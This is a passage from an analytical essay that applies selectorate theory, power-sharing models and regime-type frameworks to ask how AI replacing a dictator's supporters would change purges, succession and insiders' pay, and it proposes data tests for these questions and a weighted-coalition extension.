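Sudduth tested the argument on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003 and found strong support for it. Both results could be right because the tests measure different things. Replacing ten disloyal generals with ten loyal ones counts as a purge in Sudduth's data, but it leaves the coalition the same size.

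### A party, a junta and a strongman

The 100 supporters could be the leading members of a ruling party, senior officers in a junta, or the appointees of a personalist ruler. If W and S are the same, the selectorate formula gives the same cost of keeping their support in all three cases. Scholars of regime types would expect the three regimes to change in different ways and at different speeds.

The party would probably change most slowly. Its leader could let older members retire without replacing them, so that nobody loses a post. But younger members would see fewer posts to wait for. In the earlier example of Magaloni's argument, loyalty was worth 225 to a politician and rebellion 200. If a tenth of the offices disappear and his chances of getting one shrink in proportion, loyalty is worth about 203 and he stays loyal. If a fifth disappear, loyalty is worth 180 and he rebels.

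If nine in ten offices disappear, loyalty is worth only about 23 to an ambitious politician. He then stays loyal only if his chance of seizing power has fallen from 30 percent to about 12 percent. The leader would therefore have to weaken ambitious politicians before abolishing the offices that keep them loyal. The resistance he faces would also depend on the party's history. Meng and colleagues point out that a party that existed before the regime usually has its own power base, whereas a party that a sitting president creates is typically his personal instrument. The leader could probably close the second kind of party within months.

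A junta would probably change early and abruptly. Its officers have weapons, and each would know that whoever gained sole command of the AI systems could do without the others. Sudduth argues that few colleagues are willing to challenge a leader immediately after a coup, so he has a chance to dismiss even the people who put him in power. If AI systems were available at that point, he might become a personalist ruler within a year or two. If he waited, his fellow officers would have time to insist on joint control.

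Joint control could make the junta last longer than past military regimes. In Geddes's example, most officers value life in the barracks at 5 and governing at 4. If automation left them with few troops to command and lowered the value of barracks life to 3, they would rather stay in government. Peaceful handovers to civilians, which have been a strength of military regimes, would become rarer.

The strongman could dismiss his 90 appointees fastest, because they have no following and nobody can veto his decision. But he would gain the least from it, because they could never restrain him. If AI could eventually replace even his closest allies, as Forethought suggests, the last ten would be at risk too. Until then, they would matter much more than the 90 did, because they would be running his machines.

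The strongman's main problem would be succession. The danger an heir poses, which Meng and colleagues call the "crown prince effect", would be greater if the heir already had access to the command system and could use it to take over early. If the strongman named no heir, the ten might fight over the system when he died.

Illness would weaken the ruler earlier. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect that when supporters think a leader is dying, he will enlarge the coalition and leave his successor to deal with the consequences. Armed machines would go on obeying a dying ruler, so he might see less need for such concessions. The engineers who kept the machines running would still have to consider who would employ them next.

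### The forecasts side by side

The table compares what the frameworks imply if AI replaces most of a ruler's supporters. The power-sharing column includes Sudduth's model, which also treats a ruler's dealings with his allies as a bargain that nobody else can enforce.

| Outcome | Selectorate theory | Power-sharing models | Regime types | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' pay | Total barely changes if S stays large; survivors get far more each | Falls if AI weakens allies, rises if they control force | Party members lose future offices; a strongman still has to pay his closest aides | No |
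| Purges | When the ruler fears a coup | When allies are temporarily weak | Slow in a party, early in a junta, easy for a strongman | Not on timing |
| Party meetings | No clear forecast | Stop once allies can no longer punish the ruler | Last longest where the party is older than the regime | Partly |
| Leader's tenure | Longer | At risk during the change, longer afterwards | Depends on who controls the AI and on the type of regime | Partly |
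| Manner of exit | Coup or revolt if supporters doubt his future | Coup if allies control the machines; otherwise death, uprising or invasion | Fewer negotiated departures, more forced ones | Mostly |
| Public goods | Fewer | Fewer if the public becomes less threatening | Worse economic results under personal rule | Yes |

Data on public goods would do little to separate the frameworks, because all three forecast a change in the same direction. Martínez Pérez found that AI surveillance was associated with less universal welfare, which fits all three. He also found that surveillance was associated with smaller coalitions, which is more useful for comparing the frameworks because it fits Boix and Svolik's model better than selectorate theory.

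Tenure is also a weak test of the frameworks, because most of their forecasts allow for longer rule and few leaders fall in any given year. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* criticises the measures of W and S that selectorate theory's claims about how long rulers survive rest on.

Purges are a better test because the frameworks disagree about their timing and researchers can date them. Sudduth's data include the year of each purge and the ranks of the officers involved, but they stop in 2003. Researchers would have to extend them to the present and combine them with Feldstein's index of AI surveillance. The results would support Bueno de Mesquita and Smith if rulers purge mostly before AI surveillance arrives, when the risk of a coup is high, and Sudduth if they purge mostly in the first few years afterwards.

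A ruler who fears a coup might buy surveillance technology and carry out a purge in the same year. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's method could help researchers allow for this, because it estimates each leader's risk of a coup from other information. They could then compare leaders who faced similar risks but differed in whether they bought the technology.

The frameworks can also be tested on who runs the defence ministry. Meng and colleagues used yearbooks, CIA directories and other sources to record whether someone other than the ruler headed it. A ruler who no longer fears his allies can abolish the post, leave it vacant or take it himself. Power-sharing models imply that these moves should become more common where AI has weakened the officer corps, while selectorate theory makes no particular prediction. But the record would be misleading if a minister kept his title while the ruler commanded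 the drones directly.

Data on party meetings are harder to interpret because a committee can keep meeting after it has stopped making decisions. The index of personalism includes an item on whether the party's executive committee merely approves the leader's decisions, which is closer to what power-sharing theorists need to know. Insiders' pay would be the clearest test, but rulers have strong reasons to hide it, and lists of ministers don't show how much money each one receives.

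### Giving coalition members different weights

To keep their model simple, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that every member of the selectorate counts equally towards a winning coalition. The invented regime shows that this assumption leaves out differences in members' power to remove the ruler. One way to combine selectorate theory with power-sharing models would be to weight each member by that power.

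One way to do this is to calculate two payments for each member. The selectorate formula gives the payment needed to keep him from joining a challenger, and the rebellion example gives the payment needed to keep him from rebelling himself. The ruler has to pay whichever is higher.

Suppose three of the ten remaining allies control the armed machines, and each has a 70 percent chance of succeeding if he turns them on the ruler. If each would gain $60 by winning and lose the equivalent of $40 by failing, the ruler has to pay him $30. The other seven can't attack the ruler, so they get the selectorate price of $10.10. The total is about $161, compared with $101 if nobody controls the machines and $300 if all ten do. This version keeps selectorate theory's idea that replaceable supporters are cheap, and also explains why the ruler pays a drone commander more than a tax expert.

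The combined version also requires much more information. Besides the original formula's four inputs (revenue, the discount factor, W and S), it needs each member's chance of success, what he would gain by winning and what he would lose by failing. Specialists can't agree on who belongs to China's selectorate, so they are unlikely to agree on its members' chances of succeeding in a coup.

A single weight for each person may not be enough either. If the machines fire only when two of the three commanders agree, none of them can overthrow the ruler alone, but any pair can. An analyst would need to know how likely each group was to succeed. Ten people can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and 100 people can form more groups than anyone could examine. A person's weight also depends on trust, since two commanders who hate each other are less dangerous to the ruler than two old friends.

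Analysts would have to infer the weights from information about who commands troops, controls ammunition or has access to the machines, rather than from how the ruler treats his allies. If they inferred that the security chief is powerful because the ruler pays him well, they couldn't then use his pay to test the theory, because they would already have used it to set his weight.

A simpler compromise is to keep W and add one number, the size of the smallest group that could turn the regime's weapons against the ruler or stop them from working. For the invented ruler, this number would be one if any of the three commanders could act alone and two if they had to work in pairs. Two regimes with the same W could then have different forecasts, and an analyst could sometimes estimate the number from the chain of command. It would still leave out how well the commanders trust one another and what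 they would gain from a coup.

Even this compromise would lose some of selectorate theory's appeal, which is that the same two numbers describe both democracies and dictatorships. Equal weights are a reasonable approximation in an election, where each voter has one vote, but much less realistic in a dictatorship, where one tank commander can matter more than a thousand party members. AI would make them less realistic still if it put the work of many soldiers under a few people's control.
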